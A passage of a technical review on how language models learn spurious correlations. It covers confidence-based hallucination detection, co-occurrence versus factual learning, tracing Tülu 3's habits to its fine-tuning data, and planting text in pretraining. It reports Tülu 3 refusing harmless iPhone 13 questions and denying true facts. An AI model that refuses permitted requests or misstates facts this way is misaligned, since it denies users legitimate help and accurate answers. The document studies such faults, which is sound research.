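−0.9005 × ln 0.9005 − 0.0995 × ln 0.0005 = 0.09 + 0.76 = 0.85.

Memorising individuals can therefore reduce the loss by only 0.85 instead of 5.30. About 89% of that 0.85 comes from the one person in ten whose value differs from the table. For everyone else, the surname already gives the right answer with high probability, so memorising the person reduces the loss very little. The model may then have no reliable way to tell a known person who fits the table from an unseen one. Fine-tuning it to refuse for unseen people would also make it refuse for some known people.

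One way to test this explanation is to report recall separately for known people who fit the table and those who do not. If the explanation is right, wrongful refusals should be concentrated among those who fit. The separate figures would also show whether the surname ever overrides a fact the model has learned. At ρ = 0.9, about 995 of the 10,000 people in the biographies would be exceptions for a given attribute, so even frequent mistakes about them would add little to the overall error rate.

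#### Guesses about different people

Whether a confident guess is an error depends partly on whom it concerns:

- If the unseen person comes from the same population as the training data, the guess is sound inference, provided that the model presents it as about 90% likely.
- If the person comes from a population where surnames say nothing about birthplaces, the guess is right only 0.5% of the time, and the model has no way of knowing this from the name.
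- If the person is in the training data and is an exception to the table, the surname's value is simply wrong.
- If the person does not exist, no birthplace is correct.

The people with changed middle names do not exist, so any birthplace the model gives counts as invented, even when it is the best possible inference from the training data.

Whether a model should guess also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" scores zero. For someone from the same population, guessing has a positive expected score when *c* is below 0.9005/0.0995, or about 9. A guess is therefore reasonable in a quiz, but not when a false statement about a person could do serious harm.

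Some researchers want models to make this kind of inference about strangers. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests how well Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classifies American voters by race from their names. To check whether the model was just recalling individuals, the author shuffled first and last names within each racial category, producing full names that appear in none of the voter files. In samples of 2,000 voters each from North Carolina and Florida, the model was at least as accurate on the shuffled names as on the real ones. The author acknowledges that the shuffled names may still occur elsewhere in the model's training data.

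When the task is to infer what a name suggests, a correct answer is not a hallucination. But "Where was this person born?" is a question about a fact specific to one individual. If the reply is a guess based on the surname, the user can't distinguish it from a remembered fact, and according to the experiments with ρ, a detector often can't either.

### The kernel-regression argument

Wang and colleagues also use kernel regression to explain mathematically why confidence fails as a detector. Kernel regression predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points, using a function called the kernel to measure similarity.

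Each example in the theoretical model is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In one region, 99% of the labels are +1, and in another, 99% are −1. These regions represent strong correlations, such as the one between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces. Elsewhere, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a model can get the training labels right only by memorising them one by one.

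The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first region, −0.98 in the second and 0 in the noisy part. The model's confidence is the prediction's distance from zero, and a detector flags an answer as invented if that distance is below a threshold. The table shows the results for a large training set.

| Type of kernel regression | Training point in the noisy part | Unseen point in the noisy part | Unseen point in a correlated region |
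|---|---|---|---|
| penalty that favours smooth predictions | near 0 | near 0 | near 0.98 |
| similarity limited to almost identical points | high | 0 | 0 |
| exact fit to the training data with good generalisation | 1 | near 0 | near 0.98 |

With the smoothness penalty, the model learns the correlations but forgets individual facts. If only nearly identical points count as similar, the model memorises the training data but learns nothing about new points, so it is useless even though detection is trivial.

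The last type, benign overfitting, fits every training label exactly and still predicts new points about as well as possible. Wang and colleagues think it is closest to a modern language model, which has to store individual facts and also generalise. A detector can catch its invented answers in the noisy part. But the model is confident about unseen points in the correlated regions, so a detector with a threshold below 0.98 accepts them.

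The theorem does not cover thresholds above 0.98, although the paper concludes that any fixed threshold fails. With an exact fit, training points have a confidence of 1, so a threshold of 0.99 could separate them from most unseen points once the training set is large enough. The gap is narrow, like the one between perplexities of 1 and 1.11. A real model may well be too imprecise for a detector to use this gap, but the theorem does not prove that.

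In the experiments, ρ is the probability that a surname determines an attribute, but in the theory it is roughly the share of the sphere that the correlated regions cover, and the correlation inside them is always 99% reliable. The theory therefore doesn't describe what happens as a single surname becomes a better predictor. Wang and colleagues tested the theory's version of ρ on a small neural network and found that detection got worse as the correlated regions grew.

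The mathematics applies to neural networks only in the limit where they are extremely wide and the similarity between any two inputs stays fixed throughout training. Language models of ordinary size can change how they represent names and facts as they learn. The theory also assumes only two possible labels, while a real question may have hundreds of possible answers. It covers only the confidence of the output, so the evidence that probes fail comes entirely from the experiments. Probes could find information in the activations that the output doesn't reveal.

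### Co-occurrence and factual association

A model can learn which words occur together without learning the fact that connects them, even if no researcher has planted a misleading cue. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) studied this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, using 20 invented countries, their capitals and the animal each capital is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

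They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 7B on one of two texts:

- The narrative text states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."
- The referencing text conveys each fact indirectly. One kind of passage assigns colours to four cities, with green for Copperton, and then says that the capital of Andoria is green. Other passages are multiple-choice questions with a letter as the answer.

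The colours and the three other cities change at random. Copperton still appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, so the referencing text does not remove all co-occurrence between the two names. But in the colour passages, a model can't predict the last word from "Andoria" alone. It has to connect Andoria with Copperton and then find Copperton's colour.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

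| Test | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

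After narrative training, the models answered direct questions perfectly but were much worse at using the same facts in other ways. The larger Llama model did no better. It scored 35.0% on the last test after narrative training and 91.2% after referencing training.

On the last test, the narrative models scored far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 animals. On the comparison between two animals, however, guessing gives about 50%, so Gemma's 55.0% shows almost no ability to use the facts, and even its 68.0% after referencing training is modest.

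Zhang and colleagues also report that the 8B Llama model scored 58.2% on a multiple-choice test after narrative training and 98.8% after referencing training. This comparison is weak evidence because the referencing text includes multiple-choice questions. They warn in their appendix that training on that template makes near-perfect scores on the test meaningless.

These results qualify what Allen-Zhu and Li found about varied wording. Ten wordings per fact were enough for the models to answer direct questions perfectly, but not to reason with the facts. The models still struggled with reversed questions, even though several of the ten wordings put the city before the country or the animal before the city.

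#### Sensitivity to negation

To see what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues compared probabilities in two ways:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that knows the fact should have a high value for both. If a model gave Copperton a probability of 0.90 after "is" and 0.88 after "is not", the negation ratio would be only 1.02, meaning that "not" made almost no difference.

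After narrative training, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1. The models had learned to output "Copperton" after "capital" and "Andoria", regardless of the sentence's meaning. After referencing training, negation affected their predictions. The narrative result resembles the OLMo-2 experiment, in which models gave the usual answer to sentences with antonyms. It also offers another explanation for those answers, because a model that has learned only to link a name with an answer would give that answer whether or not it recognised the sentence pattern.

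#### Where the model stores each kind of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues then restored the fine-tuned models' layers to their original values, a few at a time, to find which changes each ability depended on. After narrative training, answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while performance on tests that required reasoning depended on changes in the lowest third, closest to the input. After referencing training, answers to direct questions depended on the lowest third as well.

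To get more out of narrative text, they therefore trained a model normally, reset the upper two thirds of its layers and trained it on the same text again. Resetting those layers removes much of the co-occurrence knowledge, so the loss rises and the lower layers can learn more. In the 8B Llama model, accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% it reached with referencing text. Training only the lowest third from the start hardly helped (40.5%), probably because those layers then learned the co-occurrences themselves.

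#### Real facts

The advantage of indirect text was smaller for real facts. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on recent additions to Wikipedia and asked it questions that required several facts.

| Training text | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.4% | 49.7% |
| direct statements | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| referencing text | 74.6% | 85.7% |

On single-fact questions, both kinds of text gave scores of about 98% to 99%. A developer who tested only those questions would conclude that direct statements worked just as well.

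The experiments covered only two styles of text and only fine-tuning, and the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Turning ordinary documents into referencing text is also harder than filling templates, because somebody first has to identify the facts in the documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that another language model could do the rewriting, but they did not test this.

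## Tracing a learned correlation to public training data

In the experiments so far, researchers planted a correlation and then checked whether a model had learned it. With a finished model they have to work the other way round, from a strange habit in its output to the text that taught it. If the developer has published the training data, they can collect four kinds of evidence:

- They can count how often a pattern occurs in the data. A high count means that the model had the chance to learn the pattern there.
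- They can find training examples that pair the same cue with the same behaviour. This gives a specific explanation, but the model might have behaved the same way without those examples.
- They can retrain the model after removing or changing the examples. If the habit disappears, the model needed them to acquire it.
- They can plant new text in the training data. This offers the most control, because they decide what the text contains and how much of it there is.

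Counting gives the weakest evidence, and finding examples gives somewhat stronger evidence. Retraining and planting are experiments, so they can establish a cause. Retraining can explain an existing model's behavior, while planting shows how a certain kind of text affects a new model.

### Models with public training data

Much of this work uses models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The institute published the training data for OLMo 2 along with checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public OLMo 2 checkpoints from before post-training and after each post-training stage. Researchers can use them to find the stage at which a habit first appears.

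Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the release as covering every stage, checkpoint and data point, and names Marin and Apertus as other fully open model families. The training set, Dolma 3, contains 5.9 trillion tokens, according to Ai2 (2025). In September 2026, IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, published a much larger open-data model as part of its K2 Horizon family. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the release also includes the methods and intermediate checkpoints.

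Only part of the training data is public for Tülu 3, which Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Chunky Post-Training*. Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 published the post-training data, including 940,000 examples for fine-tuning, but Meta has not released Llama 3.1's pretraining data.

| Model | Parameters | Public training data | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
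| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | all stages | includes each stage of post-training |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | all stages | all stages |
| K2 Horizon | up to 375 billion | yes | intermediate checkpoints |
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | post-training only | each stage of post-training |

### Counting sentence patterns

A year before the OLMo-2 fine-tuning experiment, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues looked for syntactic templates in the pretraining data of the first OLMo (*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, 2024). They first used software to label every word of the model's output with its part of speech. When the model summarised film reviews, 97% of its summaries contained at least one template of six part-of-speech labels, compared with 46% of human-written summaries.

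To see whether the templates also occurred in the training data, Shaib and colleagues randomly sampled 10 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining set, and listed the sample's 50,000 most common six-label sequences. The list contained 75% of the model's templates but only 34% of randomly chosen non-template sequences. (The abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the comparison as one with human-written text.) The templates also ranked higher on the list, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences.

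A sequence missing from this list may still occur in Dolma, because the search covered only the most common sequences in a sample. With 36 labels, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible sequences of six, and the list contains one in every 44,000 of them. It still includes a third of the comparison sequences, which shows how often English reuses a small number of patterns. A model trained on another large collection of English text would probably produce many of the same templates. The count therefore shows that OLMo could have learned its templates from Dolma, but not that Dolma in particular was responsible.

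Shaib and colleagues concluded from model checkpoints that the model learned the templates early in pretraining rather than during fine-tuning. At the first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, text that matched a template had an average perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other six-token stretches.

They also tested whether OLMo would reproduce the pattern of a particular passage. They prompted it with the beginnings of passages that occur many times in Dolma and compared its continuations with the originals. On average, 5.3% of the continuations matched the originals word for word, and 6.4% matched their sequence of parts of speech. In the difference, about 1% of cases, the model kept the pattern but changed some of the words. In a passage about industrial property, for instance, it replaced a rent of $5.94 per square foot with $13.92. This test links the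 output to a specific text more closely than a count does, although the prompt already contained the beginning of that text.

None of these measurements shows whether a template is correlated with a particular subject. To test that, a researcher needs the template's predictiveness ratio in each domain. Web text isn't sorted by subject, so the researcher would first have to classify it. Post-training data is easier to study because developers usually assemble it from separate datasets, each made for a particular task.

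### Searching for text that matches a reply

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that highlights the parts of a model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining through post-training.

Reading through that much text for every reply would take far too long, so the tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows each position, much as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. To find the longest match starting at a given token, the tool looks up where the rest of the reply, from that token onwards, would appear in the index. If the exact text isn't there, one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible beginning with it, so a single lookup is enough. The tool repeats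 this for every token in the reply and discards matches that lie within longer ones.

Many of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases. To find the distinctive ones, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match, which gives a low score to long matches and rare words. It keeps the lowest-scoring matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the reply. For a reply of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, the limit is 23 matches. The program retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well they fit the prompt and reply. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

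The documents are often only loosely related to the reply. When GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the first document shown averaged 1.82. Liu and colleagues also warn users not to treat a match as the cause of what the model wrote or as evidence for it. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool can show a web page with the same words, but the model may have learned the fact from many other pages.

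OLMoTrace's main weakness for tracing spurious correlations is that it finds only identical wording. Two sentences from the same template with different names in the slots share only the short pieces between the names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows a similar problem in code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace found the source of seven-token pieces better than a competing method, but it did much worse on pieces longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match.

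### Finding an unexpected phrase in Tülu 3's training data

Both methods require a researcher to know what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a method that can find unsuspected correlations and applied it to Tülu 3.

#### How the search works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a language model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. For an activation vector **x**, it computes

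**a** = σ(W₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = W₂**a** + **b**₂

Here **a** is the longer list, **x̂** is the reconstruction and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors **b**₁ and **b**₂ to bring **x̂** close to **x** while keeping most entries of **a** at zero. Because only a few entries can be active at a time, each one tends to correspond to a recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of dogs. Another language model names each entry by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

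Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 entries, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They used Llama only to read the text, so it didn't matter which model had written the text or would later train on it. For each prompt and response, they recorded which entries became active on at least one token, producing a checklist of thousands of properties.

They then measured how strongly each pair of properties goes together, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

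NPMI = ln[P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))] / −ln P(A and B)

The numerator is the logarithm of the predictiveness ratio, with two properties in place of a template and a domain. The denominator scales the result so that it equals 1 when the two properties always occur together. Suppose 10% of prompts contain a list, 10% of responses express a hope, and 9% of examples have both. The ratio is 0.09/(0.1 × 0.1), or 9, and the NPMI is 2.20/2.41, or 0.91. Many strong correlations are uninteresting, such as the one between "dog" and "pet", so the method ignores pairs of properties whose names have similar meanings.

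To test the autoencoder method, the researchers hid ten texts with planted correlations among 990 ordinary ones. In some of the ten, for example, Croatian text always came with many emojis. The method recovered these correlations. The researchers also asked a language model to find unexpected correlations, and it found the planted ones when the texts were in one order but missed them in another.

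#### From a correlation to a trigger

In a sample of 10,000 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples, properties related to mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting code used for formulas) in the prompts correlated with "hope" in the responses. Reading the examples showed that this was because many responses to mathematical problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language model used for comparison had missed this correlation. According to the Tülu 3 paper, the developers had given the model that generated these examples a formatting instruction that included the sentence. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the developers wanted Tülu 3 to learn it.

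The training prompts had several properties that could have become the trigger. Besides being mathematical, many had numbered parts and told a story about a character. The researchers therefore generated new problems that varied these properties separately. A problem could have several parts, one part, or one part with its information in a list, and a named character, an unnamed character, or none.

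Tülu 3 said "I hope it is correct" mainly in reply to problems that had several parts and featured a character. It also said this in reply to some programming problems of that form, and less often to programming problems with one part and no character. The model had therefore tied the phrase partly to the form of the question, not just to mathematics.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used the phrase. Meta trained it from the same pretrained Llama that Ai2 used for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, so the difference must come from post-training. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the suspicious examples, because the two models' post-training differed in many other ways.

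### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Murray and colleagues started with the model's behaviour and searched for the data behind it. They argue that post-training data comes in "chunks", each meant to teach a certain behaviour, and that a model can learn to produce that behaviour in response to an incidental feature of the chunk. They found many candidate failures with an automated search, which they also ran on commercial models. Because Tülu 3's training data is public, they could look there for the cause of its failures.

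They built a tool called TURF for this purpose. One of the failures they traced was that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a prompt merely used elaborate language. The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every response. The program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings.
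2. A language model describes the faulty reply without knowing what is wrong with it. Another, which does know, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the fault. In this case, the important one was that the reply provided extensive code examples.
3. The program retrieves the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that are most similar to the chosen one.
4. It counts which groups of prompt descriptions occur most often in the same examples, and selects the one with the highest count that also fits the faulty reply's prompt.

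The judge in the second step is not told the fault because a judge that is told tends to give useless descriptions, such as "didn't follow instructions".

For the code failure, 831 of the 1,000 matches had highly formal and elaborate vocabulary in the prompt. That count would not be surprising if most of Tülu 3's training prompts used formal vocabulary, so a researcher should also compare it with the feature's overall frequency, as the predictiveness ratio does. In this case, a word search supports the explanation. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single dataset of programming tasks.

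TURF also traced "I hope it is correct" to prompts that typically contain two related mathematical problems, labelled "1." and "2." or "Role A" and "Role B". The correlation covers more than 100,000 examples, and 93% of the responses to prompts with the numbered labels contain the phrase. If about 100,000 of the 940,000 fine-tuning examples contain the phrase, its overall rate is just under 11%, so it is about nine times as common in responses to prompts with the numbered labels.

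Far fewer examples can also have an effect. The fine-tuning data contains only 220 prompts that teach Tülu 3 who made it, yet the model sometimes claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models. Tülu 3 also refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search of the training data for "iPhone 13" found several refusals of requests for the phone's technical details. A researcher who looked only for the most frequent patterns would miss cases like these.

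#### Changing the prompt

One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, numinamath, uses LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of its responses call sympy, a software library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so when it imitates these responses it has to make up the output. A quick way to test whether LaTeX triggers this behavior is to add it to prompts that lack it.

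Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another collection without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The effect persisted through the last stage of its post-training, which rewards correct answers to math problems.

They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which usually call for a short answer such as "yes" or "no". Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results for Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, changed very little, so it is unlikely that the new layout simply made the questions harder.

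Both tests show that the cue affects the model's answers, but neither changes the training data, so they don't identify which examples led the model to respond that way.

### Retraining on altered data

To test where models learned the phrase "I hope it is correct", Murray and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with varying numbers of two-part problems that contained it. Separately, they varied the number of two-part problems from which they had removed the phrase. Removing only the phrase keeps the mathematics in the training data, so seeing less mathematics can't explain why a model stops using the phrase.

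With no examples containing the phrase, the model never used it. In the other runs, the frequency of the phrase depended on the mix of examples with and without it. This is what the training loss should produce. If a share *q* of the two-part problems have the phrase and nothing else in the prompt predicts it, a model that uses the phrase with probability *p* has an average loss of

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

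This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With 3,000 examples that have the phrase and 1,000 that don't, the model does best by using it 75% of the time. The examples without the phrase therefore make the model less likely to use it, even though none of them contains an instruction to avoid it.

This experiment gives much better evidence than the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the researchers changed only the examples in question. It also shows that pretraining alone did not cause Tülu 3's habit. Pretraining may still have made the phrase easier to learn, for example if Llama's pretraining data included similar solutions from the web, but nobody outside Meta can search that data.

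The same paper describes a second retraining experiment, on a more harmful habit. About 250 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples correct a false assumption about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true statements in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers retrained it with different numbers of these corrections and of similar questions with true assumptions. Removing corrections reduced the false denials, as did adding true examples, and the retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

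The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to disagree with users when appropriate. Leaving out the whole set lowered the general rate of denials, so the specific format and the broader training in disagreement both contributed. A tool that reports one trigger for each fault can miss this kind of interaction.

#### Later training and larger models

These experiments repeated only the fine-tuning stage. Tülu 3 went through two more stages: training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The public checkpoints show that these stages strengthened some learned habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. Murray and colleagues therefore cannot predict from the fine-tuning data alone how strong a habit will be in the finished model.

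The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 share the same fine-tuning data. In the behaviors the researchers measured, all three had learned the correlations in that data, and the 8-billion-parameter model followed them most consistently.

Repeating the pretraining of a large model to test one explanation would take far more compute than repeating its fine-tuning. Influence functions might avoid the need to retrain. They estimate how much a training example affected a given answer by using the gradients from training, which describe how each example pushes the parameters. Liu and colleagues consider them too compute-intensive for datasets with trillions of tokens. Researchers therefore usually train a much smaller model to establish what a pattern in pretraining data does.

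### Planting text in pretraining data

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, added text built around grammatical templates to the pretraining data of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). They wanted to know whether models fail at certain constructions because those constructions are too rare in web text.

They measured this with BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. One type of pair tests where "only" must appear for "ever" to be grammatical. "Only the students who Mary knows have ever complained" is grammatical, but "The students who only Mary knows have ever complained" is not.

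The basic model made 20 training passes over 100 million tokens of web text. For each of the nine constructions on which it scored below 50%, the researchers replaced 1% of the text with new documents. Another language model wrote these documents as stories, articles and other genres, and each included a sentence that followed the required template. The million new tokens contained about 3,000 such sentences. For a control model, the researchers replaced 1% of the text with random synthetic text, to check whether generated text helped by itself.

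The table gives the accuracy for three of the nine constructions, in percent. The last three columns are for different amounts of targeted text.

| Construction | No added text | Random text, 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only" and "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "It's herself that Anna blamed" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| "The girls who met Alice hurt themselves" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

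With 1% of targeted text, accuracy improved on eight of the nine constructions, and overall performance on BLiMP stayed about the same or rose slightly. For sentences like the one about Anna, 0.01% was nearly enough. That is about 30 sentences in 100 million tokens, though the model saw each of them 20 times. The model outperformed Llama-3 70B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and scored 49.6% on this construction.

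More planted text did not always help. Accuracy on "only" fell as the share of planted text increased from 0.01% to 0.1%, then rose again, and accuracy on the last construction in the table stayed below 50% at every amount. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that a nearby noun, such as "Alice", may interfere with the model's use of "girls". The paper tests only one small model, so it doesn't show how much planted text a larger one would need.

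#### What planting could reveal about spurious correlations

A score of 20.9% on the grammar test is far below chance, so the model must have been using some cue that favoured the wrong sentence. The successful models may also have relied on a spurious correlation. The planted sentences followed the same templates as the test sentences, so a model could improve by learning common word sequences without learning the grammatical rule. Testing the same rule in differently built sentences would help show which it had learned.

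*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* comes closer to planting a spurious correlation, between surnames and facts such as birthplaces, by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM2. But the researchers had not controlled the model's earlier training.

A similar experiment could test the link between sentence patterns and subjects from the start of pretraining. A researcher would train one model on data with added documents in which a certain pattern appears only in sentences about geography, and a second model on data with added documents that spread the pattern evenly across subjects. Ordinary web text would also contain the pattern, so the researcher would first have to count how often it appears there and calculate how much the added documents change its predictiveness ratio.

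The amount of text needed at full scale is uncertain. One percent of Dolma 3 would be 59 billion tokens, and even 0.01% would be 590 million. If the number of examples matters more than their share, as in the fine-tuning contests between 37 cues, far less might be enough. Researchers could test this before paying for a large run by training small models on different amounts of web text, with the same number of planted examples in each.

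## Testing finished models with five wordings

In the paper that reports the OLMo-2 experiment, Shaib and colleagues also describe a benchmark meant to test whether a finished model links sentence patterns with subjects. It reuses their five wordings (exact, synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase). They ran it on OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy usually fell on the prompts they call cross-domain. However, because of how the benchmark sorts prompts, accuracy on those prompts would also fall for a model that had learned no spurious correlation.

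### How the benchmark works

The researcher has to know which datasets the model trained on, but not which inputs appeared with which templates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect templates from a fine-tuning set. Some sets come with fixed templates, and for others a program can find common part-of-speech sequences in the prompts.
2. Put every input into every template, and write the four other wordings of each template. With *n* inputs and *m* templates, this gives *nm* exact prompts and 4*nm* others.
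3. Run the exact prompts and sort the combinations of input and template by the model's answers. The combinations it gets right are "in-domain", and the rest are "cross-domain".
4. Run the other four wordings and calculate accuracy separately for the two groups.

Suppose there are five templates, and the model answers "France" for Paris with templates 1, 2 and 4. Those three are in-domain for Paris, and templates 3 and 5 are cross-domain. The in-domain synonym score covers the synonym versions of templates 1, 2 and 4.

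"In-domain" therefore means something different here than in the OLMo-2 experiment, where the training data determined which template belonged to which relation. The benchmark uses the model's success instead. Shaib and colleagues also leave out inputs that the model gets right with every exact template, because these have no cross-domain counterpart.

They took their templates from FlanV2, the set of templated tasks that Longpre and Roberts (2023) describe in *The Flan Collection*. Part of the collection is copied in *flan2021 submix original subset v2* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A typical prompt there consists of the tweet "i'm 10x cooler than all of you!" followed by "What is the sentiment of this tweet?", and the expected answer is "positive". Another copy on Hugging Face numbers the templates from 0 to 9 and includes the wording "Predict the sentiment of this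 tweet."

The two main tests use Sentiment140, a set of tweets to classify by sentiment, and E-SNLI, a version of the SNLI inference data with written explanations. In both tests, a program searched the model's reply for the correct label. Sentiment140 has three labels according to TensorFlow, whose library includes the dataset. E-SNLI also has three, so guessing would be right about a third of the time on either test.

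### The six behaviour profiles

To interpret the scores, Shaib and colleagues describe six patterns of results:

| Profile | In-domain accuracy | Cross-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (has not learned the task) | low | low |
| Correct | high on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | the same |
| Memorised entities | high on all five wordings | high on all five wordings |
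| Memorised prompts | high on exact only | not needed to identify this profile |
| Word-domain correlation | high on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | low on all five wordings |
| Syntactic-domain correlation | high on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | much lower |

A model that has memorised entities connects Paris with France regardless of the rest of the prompt, while one that has memorised prompts fails when the wording changes.

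The last two profiles both involve a large cross-domain drop and differ only in the in-domain antonym and disfluent scores. As with the risk measure, the paper sets no thresholds, so assigning a model to a profile takes some judgment.

### Results on four models

The first number in each cell is the in-domain accuracy, and the second is the cross-domain accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
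|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment140** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| **E-SNLI** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
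| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.21 |

On Sentiment140, synonym accuracy fell by 0.37 for OLMo-2, 0.00 for Llama-4, 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.33 for GPT-4o. On E-SNLI, it fell by 0.15, 0.03, 0.31 and 0.23 for the same models in that order. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these datasets.

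Shaib and colleagues conclude that even large models with extensive post-training rely on correlations between syntax and domain. They see signs of this in the Sentiment140 results for OLMo-2 and GPT-4o and in the E-SNLI results for GPT-4o-mini. They attribute Llama-4's nearly unchanged E-SNLI scores to memorisation. Zewe reported more broadly that this reliance significantly lowered the performance of models like GPT-4 and Llama, but the synonym results for Llama-4 don't support that.

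An appendix covers two more FlanV2 datasets but leaves out Llama-4. Chain-of-Thought Sensemaking tests common sense, and Newsroom asks for summaries of news articles. The researchers scored each summary by the two-word sequences it shared with a reference summary (ROUGE-2) and counted it as correct if it scored above a cutoff.

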